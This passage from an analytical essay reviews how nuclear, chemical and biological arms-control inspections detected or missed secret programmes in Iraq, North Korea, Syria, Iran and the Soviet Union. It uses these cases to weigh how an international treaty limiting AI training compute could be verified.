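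A second rule sets how soon inspectors should notice a loss. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that the target should roughly match the time a state would need to turn the stolen material into a weapon, assuming it had already built and tested everything else in secret. In practice the interval is about one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for used reactor fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. Critics cited by Baker think both rules are too lax, because a competent designer could need only an eighth to a half of the official quantity, and modern centrifuges work much faster than those the agency assumed.

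Inspectors keep the work manageable by checking a random sample. Suppose a store holds 1,000 cans with 2 kg of plutonium each, and the government wants to secretly remove 8 kg. It could empty four cans, or take 80 grams from each of 100 cans. Inspectors would have to check about 440 cans for a 90% chance of finding an empty one, but they could weigh each can quickly. They would need to check only 22 cans for the same chance of finding one that is missing 80 grams, but they would have to measure each can precisely enough to notice a 4% loss. The agency uses both kinds of check, and aims for a 90–95% chance of detecting the removal of a significant quantity of the most sensitive material.

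Safeguards at declared facilities have worked very well. Baker finds that in about 50 years, no government has tried to remove a significant quantity of uranium or plutonium from a site where full safeguards applied. Iraq and Yugoslavia planned to, but never carried out their plans. The states that cheated built separate, undeclared facilities, which the original agreements gave inspectors little power to investigate. The negotiators had expected intelligence agencies to find and report secret plants, and had thought that few countries could build a complete set of them. They also doubted that governments would let foreign inspectors search wherever they wanted.

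### Iraq before 1991

After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq began a secret programme to enrich uranium. It relied mainly on giant electromagnets, a method that the United States had used for the Hiroshima bomb and later published. Most experts considered the method obsolete because it was so wasteful, and Western export controls largely overlooked the equipment. Inspectors for an AI treaty could similarly miss secret training if they looked only for the most efficient way of training a model.

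Iraq kept a nuclear programme secret for about nine years. Inspectors regularly visited the country's main nuclear research centre throughout that time, while secret work went on in buildings next to the ones they were checking.

Inspectors exposed Iraq's secret programme only after a US-led coalition defeated the country in 1991. The UN Security Council gave them exceptional powers to go anywhere in Iraq, and that summer they found the magnets with the help of a defector and satellite photographs. They also learned that after invading Kuwait, Iraq had planned to seize uranium from a safeguarded reactor and rush to build a single bomb. Iraq gave up the plan because coalition bombing had accidentally destroyed other equipment it needed.

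Inspectors then thoroughly dismantled the programme over several years. The next failure was in the opposite direction, when the United States wrongly accused Iraq of reviving it. In early 2003, the agency reported that it had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme, and that documents about an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were forgeries. The United States invaded anyway, and its own investigators later confirmed that the programme had ended in 1991. Inspectors had correctly cleared Iraq of the nuclear charge, but that could help only if the accuser believed them.

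### The Additional Protocol

In response to the discovery in Iraq, the agency started to use some powers it already had, such as taking environmental samples, and then negotiated a new agreement, the Additional Protocol, which it approved in 1997. A state that adopts the protocol has to report more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines, centrifuge factories, research that uses no nuclear material, and other buildings on nuclear sites. Inspectors can visit those places at 24 hours' notice or less. They can also ask to take samples almost anywhere else in the country, although a state that cannot grant access may offer a nearby location instead.

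Sampling works because enrichment scatters microscopic particles of uranium that are difficult to clean up. An inspector wipes a cloth over a surface, and a laboratory can tell whether anyone has enriched uranium there. But inspectors still have to know which building to visit. Baker looked at the four countries where the agency investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear sites. The agency did not find any of the sites mainly through its ordinary procedures. It learned of those in Syria, North Korea and Iran mainly from national intelligence agencies, and in Iraq it was using its special post-war powers. Inspectors make a tip more credible, which matters because few governments will act on another country's intelligence alone.

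The protocol is voluntary. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, 137 of the 182 states with full safeguards had brought it into force by the end of 2024. The agency concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of them. For most of the rest, it could confirm this only for the material they had declared.

Baker knows of no state that has secretly built or run a plant for enriching uranium or making plutonium while applying the protocol, and considers this a strong record. But the record is short, and states with something to hide are less likely to sign. Inspectors discovered that Iran had engaged in some undeclared nuclear activities while applying the protocol, but they could not work out the details without Iran's full cooperation.

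Every strong nuclear inspection system grew out of a weaker one, so Baker recommends starting with an incomplete system for AI whose powers are easy to extend. That seems sensible if there is time to extend them. Six years passed between the discovery in Iraq and the new protocol, and 45 states with full safeguards still hadn't brought it into force a generation later. If algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given model threefold a year, the compute needed falls more than 700-fold in six years. An AI treaty would probably need to give inspectors the power from the start to tighten limits and search new places, because amending it after a failure could take too long.

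### North Korea

North Korea hid how much plutonium it had made. It joined the NPT in 1985 but delayed its safeguards agreement until 1992. That year, it declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, in 1990.

Inspectors exposed North Korea's lie within months by analysing plutonium samples. One type of plutonium slowly decays into the element americium, so the ratio between the two shows how long ago the plutonium was separated. The samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium several times over about three years. American satellite photographs then revealed two sites that seemed to hold undeclared waste. When the agency asked to inspect them in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty.

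After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June 1993, a day before it would have taken effect. A 1994 deal between the two countries froze plutonium production for eight years, and inspectors monitored the freeze. The deal broke down in 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly pursuing enriched uranium as well. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in January 2003 and tested its first weapon in October 2006.

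Detection worked very well in this case. The agency caught a false declaration in its first round of inspections, 14 years before the test. The response to that discovery failed, although the freeze did delay the bomb, probably by several years.

### Syria's reactor

Syria secretly built a reactor suited to making plutonium. It stood in the eastern desert at Dair Alzour, inside a building that disguised the reactor's shape. Construction took about six years, and American officials said that North Korea had helped.

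Israeli intelligence identified the Syrian reactor in 2007, and Israeli aircraft destroyed it that September, apparently before it had started running. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency played no part in this. They first visited in June 2008, after Syria had cleared the site, and found particles of processed uranium. Syria refused most further access, and the agency never used its right to demand a special inspection. In 2011 the agency concluded that the building had "very likely" been a reactor, and its governing board reported Syria to the Security Council, which took no action.

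The inquiry did show why detailed questions are useful. A government that has to explain each purchase must keep its explanations consistent with each other and with documents in other countries. Syria had bought large quantities of barite, a mineral that can be used in radiation shielding, and said it was for hospital treatment rooms. According to Baker, the shipping papers described it as material for filtering acid, and Syria had stopped further deliveries after the bombing.

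### Iran's Natanz and Fordow

Iran began secret work on centrifuges in the mid-1980s. In August 2002, an exiled opposition group revealed that it was building a large underground enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant had been under construction for about two years, but inspectors had missed the research behind it for 17 years. Baker agrees with analysts who think American intelligence had tipped off the International Atomic Energy Agency before the exiles went public. After the revelation, Iran admitted to much of the earlier work, opened Natanz to inspectors and voluntarily applied the Additional Protocol from December 2003 to February 2006.

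Iran worked in secret for about three years on its second hidden plant, inside a mountain at Fordow. Western intelligence agencies found it, and Iran disclosed it to the IAEA in September 2009, reportedly after realising that they knew. The plant had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, far too few to supply a power station but enough for roughly one bomb a year. Iran claimed it had broken no rule because an older version of its agreement let it wait to declare the plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The IAEA held that Iran had to declare a plant as soon as it decided to build one.

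Sanctions followed, and then a deal in 2015 that limited enrichment and let inspectors monitor uranium mines and centrifuge workshops. The United States left the deal in 2018. Iran openly expanded its enrichment, and in February 2021 it again stopped applying the Additional Protocol. On 12 June 2025, the agency's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing to cooperate over undeclared material and sites. The same day, Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing that morning, as Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) recounts. The United States joined the attack nine days later.

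The Institute for Science and International Security (2025), an American research group, judged that the attacks had destroyed or disabled all of Iran's almost 22,000 installed centrifuges. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran also had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% when the bombing began, of which inspectors had verified all but 8 kg. That amount contains about 265 kg of U-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The agency and Western powers believe that most of it survived, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*. But inspectors have not been able to check since the bombing, and they no longer know where all of it is.

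The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* notes that Iranian officials have said the damage has stopped enrichment. The agency cannot confirm that either. Iran argues that attacks on safeguarded sites, which the United States and Israel resumed in February 2026, make normal inspections impossible. Iran did let inspectors into its Bushehr power station in early June. In September, the agency's board reported Iran to the Security Council, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. By mid-November, the agency still did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at a board meeting on 19 November.

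The bombing greatly reduced Iran's known capacity to enrich uranium, but it also caused the rest of the world to lose track of the most dangerous material. If Iran does have a small hidden plant, inspectors are less able to find it than they were in early June 2025.

### How long secrets lasted

The hidden sites give a crude estimate of the yearly chance of discovery. Iraq's enrichment programme stayed hidden for about nine years, the Syrian reactor for six, Fordow for three and Natanz for two. That is four discoveries in 20 years, or about a 20% chance a year. If we keep Iraq's nine years but don't count its discovery, because that took a war, the chance falls to 15%. At that rate, a three-year project would go undetected about 61% of the time.

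Four cases are too few for a precise estimate, and this one has errors in both directions. It leaves out any site that was never found, which makes discovery look too easy. It also covers years when inspectors nearly always had weak powers and commercial satellite photographs were often scarce or unavailable, which makes discovery look too hard. Still, it suggests that a government starting a secret project in those decades could reasonably expect several undisturbed years. That was seldom enough to build a bomb, which took most of these countries a decade or more. Whether it would be enough for an AI project depends on how fast the project could move.

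### Treaties between the superpowers

Under the NPT, strong states mostly monitor weaker ones. An AI treaty between the United States and China would look more like the agreements under which the United States and the Soviet Union policed each other.

In 1963, an attempt by the United States and the Soviet Union to ban all nuclear tests failed over inspections. Tests in the air were easy to detect from a distance, but seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes how the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year while the Americans asked for seven. Each number reflected how much doubt the government could tolerate, not a technical calculation, and the Soviets also saw inspections as a chance for espionage. There were other disagreements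 too, and the final treaty banned tests everywhere except underground. The two countries went on to carry out more than a thousand underground tests.

Detection later improved, and a global network of about 300 monitoring stations detected all six of North Korea's known tests. But the 1996 treaty that would ban every test has never come into force, because several states whose ratification it requires have not ratified it. As with the 1963 treaty, negotiators of an AI agreement could settle for limiting large training runs in known data centres and leave out the research and small experiments that are hardest to detect. Such an agreement would be easier to verify, but much AI progress could continue outside it.

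On-site inspection came in 1987 with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It banned all land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km, and the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed more than 2,600 of them. Each country stationed 30 monitors outside one of the other's missile factories to check what came out. A banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, looked the same from outside as a permitted one, the SS-25. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026), experts developed a detector that told them apart by the neutrons from their warheads.

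These inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty had scheduled. Russia then developed a new cruise missile, the 9M729. American intelligence officials later said they thought Russia had disguised the tests by splitting them into two kinds. It flew the missile well beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for a weapon meant for ships or aircraft, and less than 500 km from a mobile launcher. Each kind of test looked permissible, but together they let Russia develop a missile that the treaty banned. The United States accused Russia of a violation in 2014, Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

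Baker tentatively judges that American monitoring was adequate in this case. By Baker's account, the United States first accused Russia about five years after development began and about two years before testing finished. Five years after the accusation, Russia had deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles, less than a fifteenth of the Soviet total before the treaty. Baker's judgement follows a standard that the American negotiator Paul Nitze set out in the 1980s: verification is effective if it reveals any militarily significant violation early enough to deny the violator its benefit. By that standard, a few dozen missiles can go unnoticed for a while without much harm when both countries have thousands of warheads.

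It is doubtful whether states could tolerate similar violations of an AI treaty. Daley points out that some of the nuclear treaties depended on parity and on each side accepting that the other could destroy it, and that an AI race may offer no such basis if the winner gains a lasting advantage. A single hidden AI project might shift the balance of power, whereas a 5% violation of a missile limit barely changes it.

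The START treaties, which limited long-range weapons, had the most thorough inspections. Under New START, in force from 2011, each side declared how many missiles and bombers it had at each base, and the other could make up to 18 visits a year at short notice. Hosts opened the missiles but put soft covers over the warheads, so that inspectors could count the warheads without seeing their design. Because the declarations were specific to each base, a single visit could expose a false declaration. Every year until the pandemic, the United States certified that Russia was complying.

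New START inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026, as Fujimoto and Benz note. Nobody had secretly evaded its inspections. The 2015 Iran deal and North Korea's membership of the NPT also ended through open decisions. On this record, an AI treaty is at least as likely to end because a government openly abandons it as because one cheats undetected.

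### How much did the treaties cause?

In March 1963, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. More than 60 years later, nine do: the five that the NPT recognises, plus India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before joining the treaty in 1991. Kennedy's figure makes a poor baseline because he was arguing for a test ban and it was partly a warning. Supporters of arms control nevertheless often cite the gap between his forecast and the outcome.

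Comparing members with non-members has a different weakness, which is that countries chose whether to join. Six countries with serious nuclear programmes and no recognised right to weapons stayed outside the NPT for its first 20 years: Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa. Four of them built bombs, and no member without that right did so in that period. But the treaty can't be credited with the whole difference, because several of the six refused to sign in order to keep the option of a bomb, while most of the countries that signed had no use for one.

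Scholars have tried to separate the two effects. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu adjusted statistically for the fact that states choose whether to join, and still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Others give more weight to American pressure, which ended South Korea's weapons programme in the 1970s, and to alliances, which protected many countries so that they didn't need their own bombs. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have argued that the treaty worked as a bargain between the two superpowers, which both wanted to keep other states from getting the bomb and were willing to pressure their own allies. Jacques Hymans finds that many governments that wanted a weapon failed to get one because they managed their scientific programmes badly.

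These explanations are more compatible than the debate sometimes suggests. Superpower pressure needs an agreed rule to enforce and some evidence of who has broken it. The NPT provided the rule and often helped provide the evidence. But an AI treaty would have to restrain the superpowers themselves. If the NPT worked mainly because Washington and Moscow could pressure weaker states, its success is little evidence of whether a treaty could restrain either of them, and the missile treaties are the better guide.

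Inspectors deserve only part of the credit for stopping the seven members that tried. A war ended Iraq's programme and an air strike ended Syria's. Libya gave up its programme in 2003, after Western agencies had penetrated its supply network and intercepted a shipload of centrifuge parts. Yugoslavia cancelled its programme itself. Iran has come close to a bomb but has not built one, after decades of sanctions, sabotage, negotiation and bombing. Routine inspections did not uncover the main secret facilities in time to stop the work in any of these cases.

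Inspections made secret weapons programmes slower and harder to run. Because the International Atomic Energy Agency was watching Iraq's reactor fuel, Iraq spent most of the 1980s on an inefficient way of making its own, and it had not made enough for a bomb when the Gulf War began. Safeguards forced other governments to build duplicate plants, buy parts through middlemen and keep projects small enough to hide. The delays gave spies, diplomats and sometimes air forces time to act.

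Nuclear treaties have probably done a great deal to delay the spread of nuclear weapons. But they would have failed completely when North Korea tested a bomb in 2006 if judged by MIRI's standard for superintelligence, under which a single successful programme means total failure. The world could live with a ninth nuclear power because a first bomb gives its owner a deterrent but very little control over anyone else.

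There may also be undiscovered programmes. Baker thinks there are unlikely to be many, partly because a weapon meant to deter or impress is of little use unless others know about it, although Israel has never officially confirmed that it has nuclear weapons. Changes of government have also exposed old programmes. A state with a secret lead in AI would have less reason to announce it, since it could use the system for research, espionage or planning without revealing it. Years without a known violation would therefore be weaker evidence of compliance with an AI treaty than with the NPT.

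## What did the chemical and biological weapons bans do about secret programmes?

Most work in chemistry and biology is civilian, like most work in AI. A pesticide factory has much of the equipment for making nerve agents, and a vaccine plant could grow anthrax. Separate treaties ban chemical and biological weapons completely, but only the chemical treaty has inspectors. Comparing the two therefore gives a rough test of what inspection achieves, although the weapons also differ.

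### Declarations, schedules and routine inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans making, storing and using chemical weapons. It came into force in 1997 and had 193 members at the end of 2025, according to *Chemical weapons and security threats* by SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) runs the treaty's inspections.

The negotiators could not list every poison, so they defined a chemical weapon by its purpose. Any toxic chemical counts as one unless its owner holds it for a permitted use, in a type and amount that fit that use. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, explains that this definition also covers chemicals nobody has invented yet.

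Inspectors cannot see what a chemical is intended for, so the Chemical Weapons Convention has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine what states must report and how closely inspectors check it.

| Schedule | Kind of chemical | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little or no use except in weapons | Sarin, VX, mustard gas |
| 2 | Some commercial use, but a serious weapons risk | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas |
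| 3 | Industry makes it in large amounts | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide |

Chlorine is on none of these lists because industry uses so much of it, but a state that fills a bomb with chlorine still violates the ban.

Each member of the Chemical Weapons Convention declares any chemical weapons it has, its former weapons factories, and industrial sites that handle more than a set amount of the relevant chemicals. Inspectors then visit to check the declarations. The American Chemical Society counts more than 5,500 inspections between April 1997 and June 2014. By then inspectors had visited over 2,000 of the more than 5,000 declared industrial sites. Trapp notes that inspectors cannot account for industrial chemicals as strictly as nuclear inspectors account for uranium, so they mostly rely on spot checks at the riskiest sites.

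Inspectors monitor weapons stockpiles much more strictly. They count the weapons, guard against their removal, and stay at the destruction plant while it operates. Eight states declared a total of 72,304 tonnes, most of it Russian or American. The OPCW (2023) confirmed that the United States destroyed the last of this on 7 July 2023.

That was 11 years after the convention's final deadline. When it was clear that the United States, Russia and Libya would miss it, the other members spent more than a year negotiating a response and chose extra reports and visits over sanctions. This worked well, probably because the delays were public and few people thought the three governments were trying to keep their weapons.

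### The inspection that nobody has requested

Routine inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention cover only declared sites. To reach undeclared sites, Article IX lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" anywhere on another member's territory, with as little as 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country. The inspected state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can cancel the inspection only if three-quarters of its 41 members vote within 12 hours to reject the request as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope.

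According to Trapp, a suspected state can still keep inspectors out of the site for up to five days, and then limit what they see to protect unrelated secrets. Nerve agents leave traces that are hard to remove in that time. An AI project could delete its files much faster, though moving its chips would be harder.

In almost 30 years, no state has requested a challenge inspection. In the convention's early years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it but never requested an inspection. Trapp, who advised the negotiators and then worked at the OPCW for 13 years, suggests that states feared the political risk, and that a failed inspection could have discredited the procedure.

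Accusers have other reasons to hesitate. They must give the information behind their suspicion, which could expose a spy. If inspectors find nothing, the accuser looks foolish or malicious, and the suspect appears innocent even if it has hidden the evidence well. The OPCW's staff can't act on their own initiative. In the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), the OPCW's head said that the secretariat had no authority to do so over alleged chemical attacks in Sudan.

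The possibility of a challenge inspection may have deterred some violations, but there is no way to tell. An AI treaty could make such inspections easier to use by giving each side a yearly quota, as New START did for visits to declared missile bases. An inspection would then be less of an accusation, and a government could use up its quota without revealing which site it suspected.

### What Syria kept

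In August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes, but then agreed with Russia on a plan for Syria to join the convention and give up its chemical weapons. Syria said it had them at 26 locations (Associated Press, 2026). During the civil war, an international mission removed about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. An American company destroyed the last of the declared stock in Texas, according to The New Arab's *Syria's chemical weapon stash '100 percent destroyed'*.

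Inspectors soon doubted that Syria had declared everything. From 2014 onwards they identified 26 gaps or inconsistencies in its declaration, and by March 2026 they had resolved only seven.

Chemical attacks continued. A joint team from the United Nations and the OPCW found the Syrian government responsible for several, including a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Russia then vetoed an extension of the team's mandate. In June 2018, the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation's own staff identify those responsible. The staff issued their first finding against Syria in 2020, which *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* describes as the first time the OPCW's secretariat had formally accused a member of using chemical weapons. The members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021.

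The United States bombed Syria after Khan Shaykhun, and again with Britain and France after a chlorine attack on Douma in April 2018. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have requested a challenge inspection instead of carrying out the second strike. One target of that strike was a research centre in Damascus where OPCW inspectors had found no violation the year before.

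Governments had an even stronger option. When Syria joined, the Executive Council told inspectors to visit any suspected site that a member named, unless the OPCW's head thought the visit unwarranted. The Council gave itself no power to stop these visits. No government used this option either. The investigators worked under arrangements that Syria had agreed to, and Trapp reports that Syria's cooperation soon declined.

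Inspectors only began to learn how much Syria had hidden after rebels overthrew its president, Bashar al-Assad, in December 2024. The new government arranged 32 visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents, according to the United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. More than 100 locations may have been involved in the old programme. In May 2026, inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* reports that they included the types Assad's forces used at Ghouta and Khan Shaykhun.

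Members restored Syria's voting rights in July, and inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs in August, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Inspectors have lost some of the evidence even with a cooperative government. In January 2026 they went to a military base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders, and learned that someone had sent the cylinders to a scrapyard a month earlier. In Flatoff's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (2026), Syria's ambassador to the OPCW said he did not expect the country's declaration ever to be 100% accurate.

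Inspectors suspected within about a year that the declaration was false, but finding the weapons took 12 years and required a revolution. If the parties to an AI treaty waited for that kind of proof before acting, they would almost certainly act too late.

### Novichok

In September 2017, the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stockpile of nearly 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons. Less than six months later, someone put a nerve agent on the front door handle of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in Salisbury, England. He and his daughter survived. A local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that July after her partner found a perfume bottle containing the same poison.

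The nerve agent used in the 2018 Salisbury attack was a Novichok, one of a family of agents designed in the Soviet Union. British scientists identified it, and OPCW laboratories confirmed their result. British prosecutors charged three men whom the police identified as Russian military intelligence officers, and a public inquiry concluded in December 2025 that President Putin must have authorised the attack. Russia denies involvement. Britain and its allies expelled about 150 Russian diplomats. But Trapp notes that Britain alluded to an undeclared Russian programme and never formally pursued the matter at the OPCW.

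In August 2020, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight from Siberia. German, French and Swedish laboratories found that he had been poisoned with a Novichok agent, and OPCW laboratories confirmed this. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had recently added some Novichok agents to its Schedule 1, but not this variant. Using it was still illegal because the ban depends on a chemical's purpose, not on whether it is listed. The European Union and Britain imposed sanctions on Russian officials, and 45 states later sent Russia formal questions under the convention. Russia responded with questions of its own. Navalny died in prison in 2024, and two years later five European governments concluded that a different poison, the frog toxin epibatidine, had killed him.

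A challenge inspection would probably have achieved little in these cases, because inspectors would have been searching Russia, the world's largest country, for a few grams of poison and perhaps one laboratory.

### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. The United States had already decided to give up its own biological weapons, and President Nixon privately called the convention a "jackass treaty". American officials expected the Soviet Union to refuse inspections, but they did not greatly fear a Soviet biological attack because they could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

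Inspection would also have been technically difficult. The size of a stock matters less in biology than in chemistry, because a small vial of bacteria can grow into a large supply within weeks. Members can complain to the UN Security Council about a suspected violation, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

Around the time it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union began greatly expanding its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories founded in about 1974 that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business. Together with the military laboratories, it employed tens of thousands of people. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that 1,000 to 2,000 of Biopreparat's scientists were experts on deadly pathogens.

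In April 1979, a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores into the air after a filter failed. At least 68 people died, according to the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. That October, according to The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'*, an émigré newspaper in West Germany published a vague report of an accident. The American government soon demanded an explanation, but it had no right to inspect the plant.

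The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson found the story about the meat plausible in the 1980s, before he led the research in Russia that disproved it. The Guardian (2001) therefore overstated the case when it wrote that Western experts never accepted the story. Meselson and his colleagues estimated that the plant had released less than a gram of spores.

The West learned the scale of the Soviet programme in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. His account showed that it was ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated. Pasechnik said that for a long time he had not realised his work violated the convention. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, defected in 1992. That year President Yeltsin admitted that the programme existed and ordered an end to it. According to a later history quoted in *Soviet biological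 weapons program*, the order was "not obeyed". Russia has never let foreign inspectors into its main military biological laboratories.

### Why the secret lasted

Scher and colleagues hope that whistleblowers would help expose a secret AI project, but Biopreparat is a discouraging precedent. If 1,500 of its staff knew enough to expose it, and Pasechnik was the first to do so after 15 years, the rate was one exposure per 22,500 person-years. At that rate, a project with 500 people who knew enough to expose it would have only about a 6% chance of exposure by one of them over three years.

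One defector is a very small sample, and the Soviet Union made it unusually hard to leave. The rate would probably be much higher in an American company, whose employees can talk to journalists and change jobs. But a government choosing where to hide a project would take this into account, and could also hide the project's purpose from most of the staff, as Biopreparat did.

Some Soviet scientists thought the United States was cheating too. After the Cold War, researchers asked former Soviet biologists why their country had broken the convention. Some said intelligence officers had suggested that the Americans were probably doing the same, since a treaty without verification would otherwise be pointless. By some accounts, American counter-intelligence had encouraged this belief by feeding Moscow false reports about a continuing American programme.

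This suspicion can't fully explain the violation. The expansion began too early for Soviet leaders to have learned much about American compliance, and the suspicion was also a convenient excuse. But some people seem to have sincerely believed it. Alibek said he did until December 1991, when he visited former American weapons sites and saw that the work had stopped. He defected the following year. Inspections two decades earlier might have deprived the programme's supporters of one of their best arguments, even if inspectors had never found a Soviet laboratory.

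### The failed protocol

From 1995, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations, visits and short-notice investigations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and that December it proposed ending the negotiations. It argued that the inspections would be too weak to catch a determined cheat, but intrusive enough to expose companies' secrets and biodefence research.

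These objections are compatible because vaccine makers and weapon makers can use the same equipment, so inspectors could learn a lot about a legitimate business without being able to rule out illegal work. The American drug industry strongly opposed the draft protocol, whereas chemical companies had helped to design the inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The American government also had sensitive projects to protect. In September 2001, the New York Times revealed that American agencies had secretly built a small germ factory from commercial parts and had worked on a copy of a Soviet germ bomb. Officials said that this was legal defensive research. Other governments also objected to the protocol, but the American withdrawal ended the talks, and the biological weapons convention still has no inspectors.

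### How much difference did inspectors make?

Inspectors oversaw the destruction of 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons, while a huge biological programme grew under a treaty without inspectors. This contrast suggests that inspection is very effective, but the superpowers may have given up their chemical weapons mainly because they no longer needed them. Modern armies had protective suits, and nuclear weapons were a better deterrent. In 1990, before the Chemical Weapons Convention existed, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop making chemical weapons and to destroy most of their stocks. Inspection probably did more to make the disarmament complete than to persuade the superpowers to disarm, because it let each side watch the other finish.

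Syria's government surrendered most of its chemical weapons because the United States threatened to bomb it. Low military value doesn't explain the surrender, since the government wanted the weapons enough to keep using them. Inspectors then removed the weapons and checked their destruction. Afterwards Assad's forces relied mainly on chlorine, which is much less deadly than sarin, and none of their later chemical attacks killed nearly as many people as the one in Ghouta. Fear of further air strikes may explain part of this restraint.

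It is less certain that inspectors could have stopped Biopreparat. The closest test is Iraq, which also had a secret biological weapons programme. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors could go anywhere in the country, but they took four years to expose the programme. They had repeatedly visited its main factory, which Iraq said made animal feed. Their breakthrough came from trade records, which showed that Iraq had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could have used. In July 1995 Iraq admitted producing biological agents in bulk, but denied putting them into weapons. It admitted filling bombs and missile warheads only in August, after Hussein Kamel, who had run its weapons programmes, defected.

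Biopreparat was much larger than the Iraqi programme, so inspectors with the same powers as those in Iraq would probably have found it in less than 15 years. But Iraq accepted those inspectors only because it had lost a war. The Soviet Union would almost certainly have refused to sign a treaty that gave foreigners such powers.

### How little does a violator need?

If inspectors had overseen the destruction of 99% of the world's chemical weapons and missed the rest, about 730 tonnes would remain, more than half the amount Syria declared. That would be of little use in a war between well-equipped armies, but it is far more than a government needs to terrorise a rebel town, which may take only a few dozen bombs. An assassin needs less than a gram, so even an inspection system that found 99.9% of all stocks would offer no protection against assassination.

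Biological weapons are harder to control because a violator can grow a stockpile from a tiny sample. A trained AI model is similarly easy to reproduce. Training it may take an enormous number of chips, but the finished model is a file that anyone who has it can copy. Destroying most of the copies would achieve little, so a treaty has to stop the training.

The risk from hidden chips therefore depends on how few are enough to produce a dangerous model. If it takes a large stock, as it does with nerve gas for an army, inspectors can miss small caches without much risk. But algorithmic progress keeps reducing the number needed, so a cache that was harmless when the treaty began could become dangerous later even if no chips are added.

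## Is AI computing power harder to hide than weapons work?

Many supporters of an AI treaty expect its inspectors to have an easier job than those who searched for nerve gas or anthrax, because frontier AI depends on chips that very few companies can make. Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, describe compute as detectable, excludable and quantifiable. Large numbers of chips take up space and draw power, so others can notice them. A government can keep chips away from someone, which it can't do with a published idea. Inspectors can count chips and calculate how much training the chips could do, whereas nobody has a good unit for measuring how useful a dataset or an algorithm is.

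The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) adds that compute is necessary, since the amount used to train frontier systems has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. But algorithmic progress keeps reducing the compute needed to reach any fixed level of capability. The argument therefore applies more strongly to a state that wants to overtake everyone than to one that would settle for matching a model a few years old.

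### A supply chain with very few makers

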